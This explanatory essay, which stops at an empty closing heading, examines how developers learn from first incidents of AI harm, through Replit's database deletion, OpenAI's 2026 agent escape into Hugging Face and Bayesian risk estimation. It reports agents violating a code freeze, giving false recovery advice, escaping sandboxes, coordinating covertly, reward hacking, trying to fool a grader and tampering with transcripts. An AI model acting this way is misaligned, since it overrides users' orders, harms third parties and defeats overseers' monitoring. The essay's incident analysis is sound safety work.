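# Generalizing correctly from the first occurrence of an unanticipated AI harm

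## First incidents and the two ways of learning the wrong lesson

When an AI system causes a kind of harm that its developer neither anticipated nor tested for, the developer has to infer from one example what caused the harm, which other failures share that cause, and what change would prevent them. Too narrow a lesson can leave the system open to a related failure, while too broad a lesson can lead the developer to give up useful behavior, or a whole product, for little gain in safety. Accident investigators and organizational researchers have worked on versions of this problem for decades. The problem takes its own form in machine learning because a developer can retrain a model on a handful of bad cases and then measure how far the change generalizes to other cases.

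### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the application's live database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes, and according to SaaStr had reinforced it with eleven warnings in capital letters. When he questioned the agent, it generated an apology that attributed the deletion to "panic" at empty query results.

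The agent also gave Lemkin the false answer that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback undoes, as The Stack pointed out, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

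What should Replit have concluded? Here are three candidate lessons.

| Lesson | What it leaves in place | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the command that the agent ran | Other ways of destroying the same records: a different command, a script, an overwrite | Almost nothing |
| Let no agent write data | Little, as far as data loss goes | Most of the product, since an agent that builds applications has to create tables and fill them |
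| Require separate permission for irreversible actions on live data | Code changes during a freeze, invented records, false answers about recovery | Some delay whenever live data needs changing |

The third is the most sensible of these, but "destructive" would be a safer word than "irreversible". Lemkin got his data back, so the deletion was reversible, and a strict reading of the rule would have allowed the event that prompted it. It would also be unwise to let the agent decide which actions can be undone, since this agent got that question wrong.

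Replit responded a little differently, and began separating test databases from live ones. Its applications had used a single database for both testing and live customer data, which Lemkin had not known and which SaaStr called the biggest issue. On July 20 the chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised a refund and a postmortem, as NDTV reported, and said that his team was working on the separation. It was in beta soon afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its rollback feature, gave the agent access to the internal documentation, and began work on a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything.

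For live data this goes further than the third lesson, because the user cannot authorize the agent to change it. According to *Production Databases*, a page in Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, although the owner can edit it by hand. When the owner publishes a new version of the application, however, Replit applies structural changes from the test database to the live one, including any deleted columns and tables. A mistake by the agent could therefore still reach live data if the owner published without checking, which is presumably one reason Replit offers a preview copy to test first.

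The repair also addressed only part of the incident. Lemkin had complained about the violated code freeze as much as the deleted database, and on July 20, days after the deletion, he reported that the agent had violated a freeze again. SaaStr wrote that one of the new features, planning-only mode, "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". The database separation had drawbacks too. In a user forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one customer accepted the reasons for it but found it annoying and asked for the old way back. Another suggested pointing the live application at the test database, which would restore the arrangement that had made the deletion possible.

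### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused harm but did not. The Replit deletion was an incident even though the data was recovered, because it took down a live database and disrupted the work. The second freeze violation, from which Lemkin reported no damage, was a near miss. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed agent failures, separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. Its example of the second kind is a demonstration in which researchers used a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to any customer.

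A *first incident* is the first known incident of a kind that the developer had not anticipated or tested for. People outside Replit can't easily judge whether the deletion strictly qualifies. Accidental deletion was a known hazard, which is why programmers have long kept test and live databases apart. The new part was that an agent ran destructive commands against written orders and then gave a false account of the remedy.

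An incident's *failure class* is the set of failures that share its cause or mechanism. *Under-generalization* means drawing the lesson so narrowly that related failures remain unfixed. *Overcorrection* means drawing it so broadly that the developer blocks acceptable behavior or withdraws a useful system. A *patch* is a change to a deployed system's instructions, filters, permissions or weights that is meant to stop a known failure. *Transfer* is a patch's effect on failures that the developer didn't use to make it. A patch with no transfer prevents only an exact repeat of the incident.

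*Exposure* is the amount of use, in sessions, tasks or miles, over which one counts incidents. Even careful developers have first incidents because deployment involves far more exposure than testing. Suppose an agent does something destructive in one session out of a million. A developer who tests it for 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing the behavior, while customers who run ten million sessions should expect to see it about ten times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events that never appeared in development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much. Outsiders usually do not know the exposure. Kumar and colleagues have 487 records but decline to compute a failure rate from them, because public disclosures do not include the total number of agent runs.

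### Where a repair can go

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the adjustment on a smaller set of examples of the behavior the developer wants. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model. Whoever deploys the model adds other parts around it. A *system prompt* is a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. *Filters* check inputs and outputs and can block them. *Tools* let the model do things such as run a database command, within the permissions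 the deployer has set. An *agent* is a model that uses tools repeatedly, choosing each step based on the last result.

A developer can intervene at any of these points, and the right one depends on the diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behavior does harm only in combination with credentials, tools and delegated authority. The changes Replit announced all fit that view. They altered what the agent could access, what it could look up and how a user could recover, and none involved retraining the model. If the underlying fault was the model's tendency to override instructions when something unexpected happens, the model still had that tendency afterwards, though it had access to less.

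### Why one event fits many explanations

When the agent deleted the database, test and live data shared one store, and the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Nothing required the agent to wait for approval before running a destructive command. Some queries had come back empty. The project had run for more than 100 straight hours, according to SaaStr, and no professional developer was supervising it.

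In the simplest kind of explanation, the failure happens exactly when every condition in some chosen subset of those six is present. There are 2⁶, or 64, such explanations, and the deletion fits all of them because all six conditions were present. The narrowest explanation requires all six, which makes the deletion a freak event and suggests a very narrow patch. The broadest requires none, so the agent would destroy data every time anyone used it. Ordinary successful sessions rule out at least that one. How broad a lesson to draw is largely a question of how many conditions to keep, and we cannot answer it from the incident alone.

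More cases can narrow down the 64 possible explanations. Suppose the developer reruns the situation with one of the six conditions removed. If the failure repeats, that condition was unnecessary, and if it doesn't, the condition was needed. Either result eliminates half of the explanations. But the same model may act differently in the same situation from one run to the next, so one rerun without the failure proves little. The true cause may also not be among the six conditions. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* treats a hypothesis from a single case as an initial conjecture for later examples to confirm or refute, which is a sensible way to treat a conclusion at this stage.

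Until those examples arrive, prior beliefs strongly influence which lesson people choose. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, an article on learning in organizations, identifies the content and strength of people's prior beliefs as the most important influence on how they react to a rare event. At a software company, for example, the database engineer might see a permissions problem, the person who trains the model might see disobedience, and the support team might see a customer who never read the manual, all citing the same logs.

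### Getting more out of a single event

In the classic treatment of this difficulty, *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. They found that organizations do this in two broad ways, by experiencing the event more richly and by simulating experience that never took place.

*Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) describes the first strategy. People attend to more aspects of the event, ideally while it is still unfolding, and keep asking what it means and how their own response is changing what they believe. They collect interpretations from more people, and more varied people, even though the result may be a "mosaic of conflicting lessons". They also evaluate the outcome using different preferences, since members of an organization disagree about how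 bad it was and what they would have accepted to avoid it. A Replit customer who lost a database and one who wants fast iteration would value the same safeguard differently, as the forum thread shows.

The second strategy uses near misses and hypothetical histories, meaning events that almost happened or could have happened had some detail been different. These are useful because the event that did occur is only one of those that could have. In a later remark quoted by Farnam Street, March said that with weak signals, noise and small samples, "realized history will deviate considerably from underlying reality". In the Replit case, Lemkin might have abandoned recoverable data if he had believed the agent about the rollback. The false answer was therefore dangerous in its own right, and would also have been dangerous after an ordinary human error. If the agent had been able to access other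 customers' projects, a possibility SaaStr raises, the damage would have spread well beyond one application. Separating test and live databases would do nothing about false answers and would not be enough to address access to other customers' projects.

Near misses are hard to learn from, however. Research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, excerpted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, showed that people who read a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions, though the same event could as easily have served as a warning. Peter Madsen, discussing a study of airlines in a Georgetown University news story, suggested that airlines may be failing to learn from near misses that fit no recognized category, or that fit one nobody considers dangerous. When a harm is unanticipated, the precursors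 of its first incident are almost by definition near misses of this kind. An AI agent that ignores an instruction but happens to break nothing, for example, seems merely irritating until it deletes something.

March and colleagues describe organizations as balancing two needs, to agree on an interpretation and to interpret history correctly, and warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither. They judge lessons by reliability and validity. A lesson is reliable, roughly, if people share it and it stays stable, and valid if it is true of the world. A lesson can be reliable without being valid. For example, a company could settle on "the agent panicked" as its explanation, teach it to every new engineer, apply it the same way to each later event, and be wrong throughout. Agreement may even make the error harder to find, because people tend to overlook information that conflicts with what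 they already believe. Ellis (2005) lists this confirmation bias among the dangers of learning from the past, along with hindsight bias, in which knowing how things turned out affects people's judgment of what came before.

After a first incident, the developer therefore starts by reconstructing the event, estimating how much it should raise the expected risk, and searching incident records for precedents. The developer then decides which other failures belong to the same class and chooses a patch. Before anyone decides to return the system to service, the developer tests whether the patch, or retraining, stops related failures and whether it also blocks harmless behavior. An agent that has to learn from its own first failure in the middle of a task must go through the same steps with far less time and usually without a second opinion.

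## Reconstructing the event and finding its cause

Evidence about an incident starts to disappear almost at once. Logs expire, engineers restart servers, and whoever stops the damage usually changes the system in the process. A developer who repairs first and investigates later can end up with a working system and no way of finding out why it failed. A safer order of work is:

1. Stop the harm but keep the evidence. Suspending an agent's run, revoking its credentials and disconnecting it from the network all leave its files in place. Deleting the machine it ran on does not.
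2. Copy the logs, prompts and settings to a place where the agent cannot write.
3. Build a timeline, noting beside each event who knew about it on that date.
4. List rival causes, including any that would be another department's fault.
5. Test each cause by replaying the event with that one factor changed.

Testing a fix takes more replays than people tend to expect. Suppose an agent deletes data in one out of five replays of the original situation. The developer adds an approval step and then sees no deletions in ten replays. That result would occur about 11% of the time even if the approval step did nothing. With twenty replays, the chance would be about 1%.

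Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes. If an agent has two routes to the internet, the failure still happens when either one is closed alone, and a careless reader of those two replays would conclude that neither route mattered. It helps to close both together, and to add a suspected factor to a situation that was safe without it.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what this kind of investigation requires when an agent is involved. Its approach draws on fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organization's practices down to one person's error. The paper sorts the causes into three kinds.

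- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that carries information between the model, the user and the tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the occasion. The task may be ambiguous, a tool may be broken or have more access than the job needs, and the information may be missing, misleading or malicious.
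- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. Ezell and colleagues use the term to sort behavior, without assuming that agents think as people do.

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. In the Replit deletion, the use of one database for both test and live data was a contextual factor, and whatever in training made the agent likely to override a freeze was a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The agent may not have recognized that the freeze covered its command, or it may have recognized this and run the command anyway. Clearer instructions might prevent the first error but would do little to prevent the second.

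Ezell and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak. Copilot may have failed to tell the commands hidden in the email from the user's requests, or it may have told them apart and followed the hidden commands anyway. The public advisories omit the records that would show which happened.

Those records fall into three groups. Activity logs hold every input and output of the model and each component around it, with timestamps. They include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which is often revealing but does not always match the process that produced the action. System documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and lists the changes in each version. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after the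 event.

Much of this information is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep for investigators who ask. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings that are harmless to share and a basic description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs, the change history and the details of each interaction with a tool. Replaying the event takes the most information, because investigators need the same model version and settings, the scaffolding code and the full inputs. After a severe incident, they may need access to the model itself.

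Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for periods similar to Anthropic's, with longer storage for risky uses. At the time, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Thirty days would not always be enough. In the largest agent incident of 2026, the alert that led the developer to discover what had happened came 90 days after the first relevant event.

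### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People disagree about what this implies for the risk from such models, but there are two detailed accounts of the events, both dated August 26. In one, a technical report, OpenAI gives the times of the main events to the minute. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

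The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments without direct internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server running a commercial product called Artifactory. Many of the agents shared one login.

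The trouble began on that server about two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they were soon using the server as a message board.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Started the board, then reached the internet through the server | In late May an internal team observed board activity and disallowed internet access |
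| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders to an alert found the board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server, causing an outage | Found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the server |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and started a new board | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 9–13 | Collected exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Reported no alert from these days |
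| July 19–20 | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

The June 27 alert was a near miss, and the July 4 outage was a small incident. Responders handled the outage competently as a server security problem. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought up a clean replacement. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI attested to METR that the switch erased the message board because the new server started empty. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not know at the time that there had been a board.

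This repair addressed the flaw the agents had used but left in place most of the conditions that had led them to use it. Many tasks still had no known solution. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate still shared a server where they could leave traces for one another. They still had enough time to keep looking for a way around a task, and nobody had set up monitoring for communication between them.

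Erasing the board also did not change the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. It had gone through training while the old board was up, and it kept whatever it had learned from using the board. According to a timeline that Willison, a software developer, took from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that training began on June 11.

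The agents recovered quickly. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and by OpenAI's timeline an agent reached an outside website at six minutes past midnight. At 16:01 on July 8, agents were writing to the new server again, now putting messages in folder names instead of files. METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00 that night. The two times seem to mark different events, since METR also found that the agent behind the board discovered it could create folders about seven hours before it used them to ask for help. Anyone building a timeline has to decide which event counts as the start.

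Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files only after the July 19 alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

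Leftovers from the earlier activity also caused trouble on July 19, when agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that other agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore had to find every remnant to contain the incident. On July 20 they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models, but on July 29 it found one more copy still running.

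### Judging the early signs fairly

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is an accurate headline, but the events of May and June were much easier to recognize as warning signs after July. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an outcome was and to misremember how unsure they were beforehand. Timelines make this worse because an investigator works backward from the harm, recording the alerts connected to it and leaving out all the alerts that led nowhere.

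The on-call staff of June 27 had traced an alert to a hacking test and found agents hacking, as they would expect in such a test. If such tests produce 200 odd-looking alerts a year and one precedes something serious, stopping the run every time would mean 199 unnecessary interruptions. That could still be worthwhile if a pause causes little disruption and the harm is severe, but the argument for it should not depend on knowing what happened in July.

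A fairer method is to write down only what each person knew on a given date, then ask what they should have done with it. OpenAI's response still looks poor by that standard. On June 27, responders established that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. Another team had seen the board in May. Yet eight days after the June alert, the leaders of incident response were dealing with the same server without knowing about the board. This information should have reached them, and we can see that without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

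OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but it gives little of the reasoning behind the decisions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from OpenAI's models or employees. This is a serious gap for the June 27 advice, because outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was reasonable without knowing the reasons for it.

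Hindsight can also make a fix look more effective than it is. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A detector should catch the event that prompted it, so its false alarm rate and its performance on misbehavior that wasn't used to build it would be more informative.

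### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI attributed the behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that keeps working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its assignment. It also blamed *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behavior more likely later. In a retrospective review, OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

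Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

This is strong evidence that frustrated agents looked for help, but it is still a correlation. Agents on hopeless tasks also tend to work longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. If that is right, models must have solved some "impossible" tasks by other means.

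For each suspected cause one can describe a replay that would isolate it, and compare that with the evidence OpenAI has published.

| Suspected cause | Replay that would isolate it | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Same agents, without the 198 unsolved tasks | The 93% figure |
| Long working time | Same tasks, with smaller budgets | More participation in the board at higher reasoning effort |
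| Contact between agents | A separate package server for each agent | More serious unauthorized communication as training went on |
| Cheating that training rewarded | Same test on earlier versions of the model | More cheating and more probing of the environment as training went on |
| Missing production safeguards | Same test, restoring one safeguard at a time | A drop of more than 100-fold after restoring two together |

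OpenAI came closest to a proper replay when it tested its safeguards. It built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. Using the system prompt and *harness* (the software that runs a model as an agent) from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was under the lighter prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and because it changed the prompt and the harness together, the results don't show which one caused the reduction. If it was mostly the prompt, a developer might worry about how easily a long task or another agent's message could override a few sentences of instruction.

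It is also unclear how well such a test can recreate the event. Around 1,200 agents used the board and acted on one another's discoveries over several days, while an agent tested alone has no other agents to learn from. OpenAI sensibly contained the research model that drove the incident by deactivating it, encrypting it and barring its own researchers from using it, but this makes it hard to replay the incident with that model.

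### What the outside investigators found

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on OpenAI's publicly sold model GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual cybersecurity filters absent. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but very few held back for that reason.

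OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR found that they were mainly seeking information about how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's AI analysts tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. They tagged about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that it did not check these labels closely and that the two motives are often hard to separate.

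Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by unintended methods. Hundreds of agents were trying to deceive this second model, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

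The agents' inferences about the scoring are another possible cause, which is missing from OpenAI's list. One could test this by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. If the rule said that only the answer counted, the agents might have submitted their improper answers and stopped. That would still have been cheating, but they would probably have left Hugging Face alone.

The agents also tampered with the evidence, developing ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, or output that the command had not produced. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that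 METR received. This is a reason for investigators to check an agent's transcript against a record that the agent could not alter.

METR's account changed considerably as it obtained more data. On the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. At that stage the team thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, referred to a phase of some large project, but it was part of an agent's name. The team learned of the successful tampering only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. To check how complete that set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. It succeeded or probably succeeded with 99.

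Even with the fuller set, three people could not read a thousand transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. METR noticed that these AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One of them described a malicious code change with an innocent label without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the analysts were deliberately lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they were.

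The inquiry also had a narrow scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything it reviewed dated from July 7 or later, and it saw only one transcript from before OpenAI erased the first board. The inquiry did not cover how the behavior arose in training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Much of the causal explanation therefore depends on evidence about training that comes only from OpenAI.

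### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan is far broader than its repair of early July. It covers four areas.

- **Security:** OpenAI is restricting network access across its research systems and running high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.
- **Monitoring:** it is extending automated review of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs, where it had focused mainly on internal coding.
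- **Training:** it is adding examples about unauthorized access and destructive actions, penalizing misaligned behavior in more of its reinforcement learning, and setting thresholds for when to intervene in a run.
- **Incident response:** it is defining which behaviors staff must escalate and who may halt a run.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks while it worked on these problems, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

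The changes to incident response address the errors of June and July most directly. OpenAI is writing escalation rules for a list of behaviors that now includes unauthorized coordination between agents. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is a false alarm.

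The published plan does little about impossible tasks, one of the named causes. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, but the plan includes no commitment to find and remove impossible tasks from other tests or from training. OpenAI explains that at its scale it is difficult to ensure every problem is solvable in the intended way. If so, agents will keep encountering impossible tasks, and the other measures will have to work even when they do.

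### The goblin investigation

Some causes are much easier to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, describes a harmless quirk in the company's models. Beginning with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No test score dropped, and nothing pointed to a specific change, but the words were easy to count, and OpenAI had an enormous number of responses to search.

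Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This comparison between versions suggested that something about the new model was responsible. A second comparison was between personalities, the optional styles that users can choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of all other responses.

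Those numbers alone would not prove that training was the cause, because people who pick a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI found the missing evidence in the reward signal it had used to train the personality, which gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

OpenAI shut off the Nerdy personality in March, but by then the model was also mentioning goblins in responses that had nothing to do with that style. The training process had rewarded playful answers, some of which happened to mention goblins. The model then produced more answers of that kind, and some of them became examples for further fine-tuning. Removing a personality from a menu does not change weights that are already trained or take the model's old answers out of the training data. Clearing the message board in July had the same limitation, though in the goblin case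 OpenAI could trace the habit to a particular reward.

GPT-5.5 still tended to mention goblins when OpenAI tested it in Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the Codex system prompt twice included an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. That instruction suppresses the symptom only in Codex. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward, which should keep later models from learning the habit, as long as the answers that the reward encouraged are no longer in the training data.

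## How much one event should raise the estimated risk

A developer can know exactly why a failure happened and still have little idea how often it will happen again. If an agent has destroyed data once in 100,000 sessions, the simplest estimate of the rate is one in 100,000, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. A true rate of one in a million would produce at least one event in that many sessions about 10% of the time, and a true rate of three in 100,000 would produce one event or none about 20% of the time.

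A Bayesian estimate combines the event with a *prior*, a description of how plausible each possible rate of harm seemed beforehand. The estimate can depend more on the prior than on the event, so two careful people can disagree about the risk after the same incident without either making a mistake.

### The estimate after one event

Let λ be the rate of events per session. If events happen independently, the number in T sessions follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly one is λT·e^(−λT). A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. To update it, multiply the prior by the probability of what happened and drop the constants:

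λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ) × λ·e^(−λT) = λ^a·e^(−(b+T)λ)

The right-hand side is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a+1, b+T), and its mean is (a+1)/(b+T).

The prior therefore works like a record of *a* earlier events in *b* earlier sessions, to which the developer adds one event and *T* sessions. If the *T* sessions had passed without an event, the mean would have been *a*/(*b*+*T*). The event itself multiplies the estimate by (*a*+1)/*a*.

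Someone who wants to assume as little as possible about the rate might use the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice which here sets a = 0.5 and b = 0. After T sessions without an event the estimate is 0.5/T, and with one event it is 1.5/T, three times as high. For 100,000 sessions, the estimate rises from one in 200,000 to one in 67,000. The second estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about one in 930,000 to one in 21,000.

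One event barely changes the estimate when a developer has long experience of the failure. If the developer has already seen 200 events in 100 million sessions, another 100,000 sessions with one event raise the estimate from 2 per million to 2.008 per million.

After a first incident there is no such record, so *a* is small and hard to choose. Setting it at 0.1 makes the event multiply the estimate by 11, while setting it at 1 makes the event only double it. The resulting estimates are closer than these multipliers suggest. With *b* still at zero, they are 1.1/T and 2/T, so people who would have disagreed tenfold without the event end up within a factor of two. They might do better to discuss how to respond if the rate is about 1.5/T than to argue about how surprising the event was.

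### Isolated or systematic

The gamma prior spreads belief smoothly over possible rates, but after a first incident people often just want to know whether it was a freak event or will keep happening.

Suppose a fault must be either isolated, causing harm once in 100 million sessions, or systematic, causing it once in 100,000. The developer initially gives the systematic fault a 1% chance, then sees exactly one event in 100,000 sessions.

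A systematic fault would produce one event on average over that exposure, and the chance of exactly one is e^(−1), or 36.8%. An isolated fault would produce 0.001 events on average, so the chance of exactly one is about 0.1%. The event is 368 times as likely if the fault is systematic. Prior odds of 1 to 99 that the fault is systematic become 368 to 99, a probability of 79%.

The expected rate rises about 70-fold, far more than under the Jeffreys prior, because this developer believed the rate was either tiny or large. The next table shows how the probability of a systematic fault after one event changes with the prior and the exposure.

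| Prior chance that the fault is systematic | One event in 10,000 sessions | One event in 100,000 | One event in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 90% | 79% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% | 0.5% |

In the last column, the incident makes a systematic fault *less* likely, because such a fault should have caused about ten events in a million sessions and only one occurred. With these two rates, a single event counts against the systematic explanation once exposure passes about 690,000 sessions. Neither explanation fits one event in a million sessions very well, so a sensible developer would add a third with a rate between the two.

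All of these figures assume that someone fixed the exposure in advance and counted every event. Selective reporting can break the calculation in either direction:

- **Choosing the window afterwards.** A developer with one event in a million sessions decides to count only the last 100,000. The answer changes from 0.05% to 79%. This is justified if an update 100,000 sessions ago introduced the fault, and otherwise it is a mistake.
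- **Hidden events.** If outsiders hear of only one event in ten, a systematic fault over a million sessions would typically produce one public report. The correct answer is again 79%, and anyone who takes the public record as complete gets 0.05%.
- **Newsworthiness.** If a freak event is ten times as likely to reach the public as an event from a systematic fault, the factor of 368 falls to 37 and the 79% falls to 27%.

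Outsiders usually don't know how many opportunities the failure had to occur or what share of such events become public. They can still say that the failure is possible, but a precise probability calculated from one news story is very unreliable.

### The chance of another new kind of incident

A first incident also raises the question of how many other unanticipated kinds of harm are still to come. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

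Suppose a developer has logged 20 incidents: seven deletions of data, five leaks of private information, three unauthorized purchases, two fabricated records, and three incidents that were each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is 3/20, so there is about a 15% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The estimate is the fraction of logged incidents that would have been of a new kind if the other 19 had happened first.

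The estimate assumes that incidents are independent draws from a stable mix of kinds and that the log is complete. New models and new uses change the mix, probably toward more new kinds. Small logs give rough estimates, and here one more or one fewer unique incident would move the estimate by about five percentage points. With only one incident in the log, the formula gives 100%, which is useless.

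How a developer categorizes incidents matters at least as much. Every incident is unique if described in enough detail, and a new kind of incident will go unnoticed if they are all filed under "agent error". It is best to settle the categories before counting incidents.

### When to suspend a system

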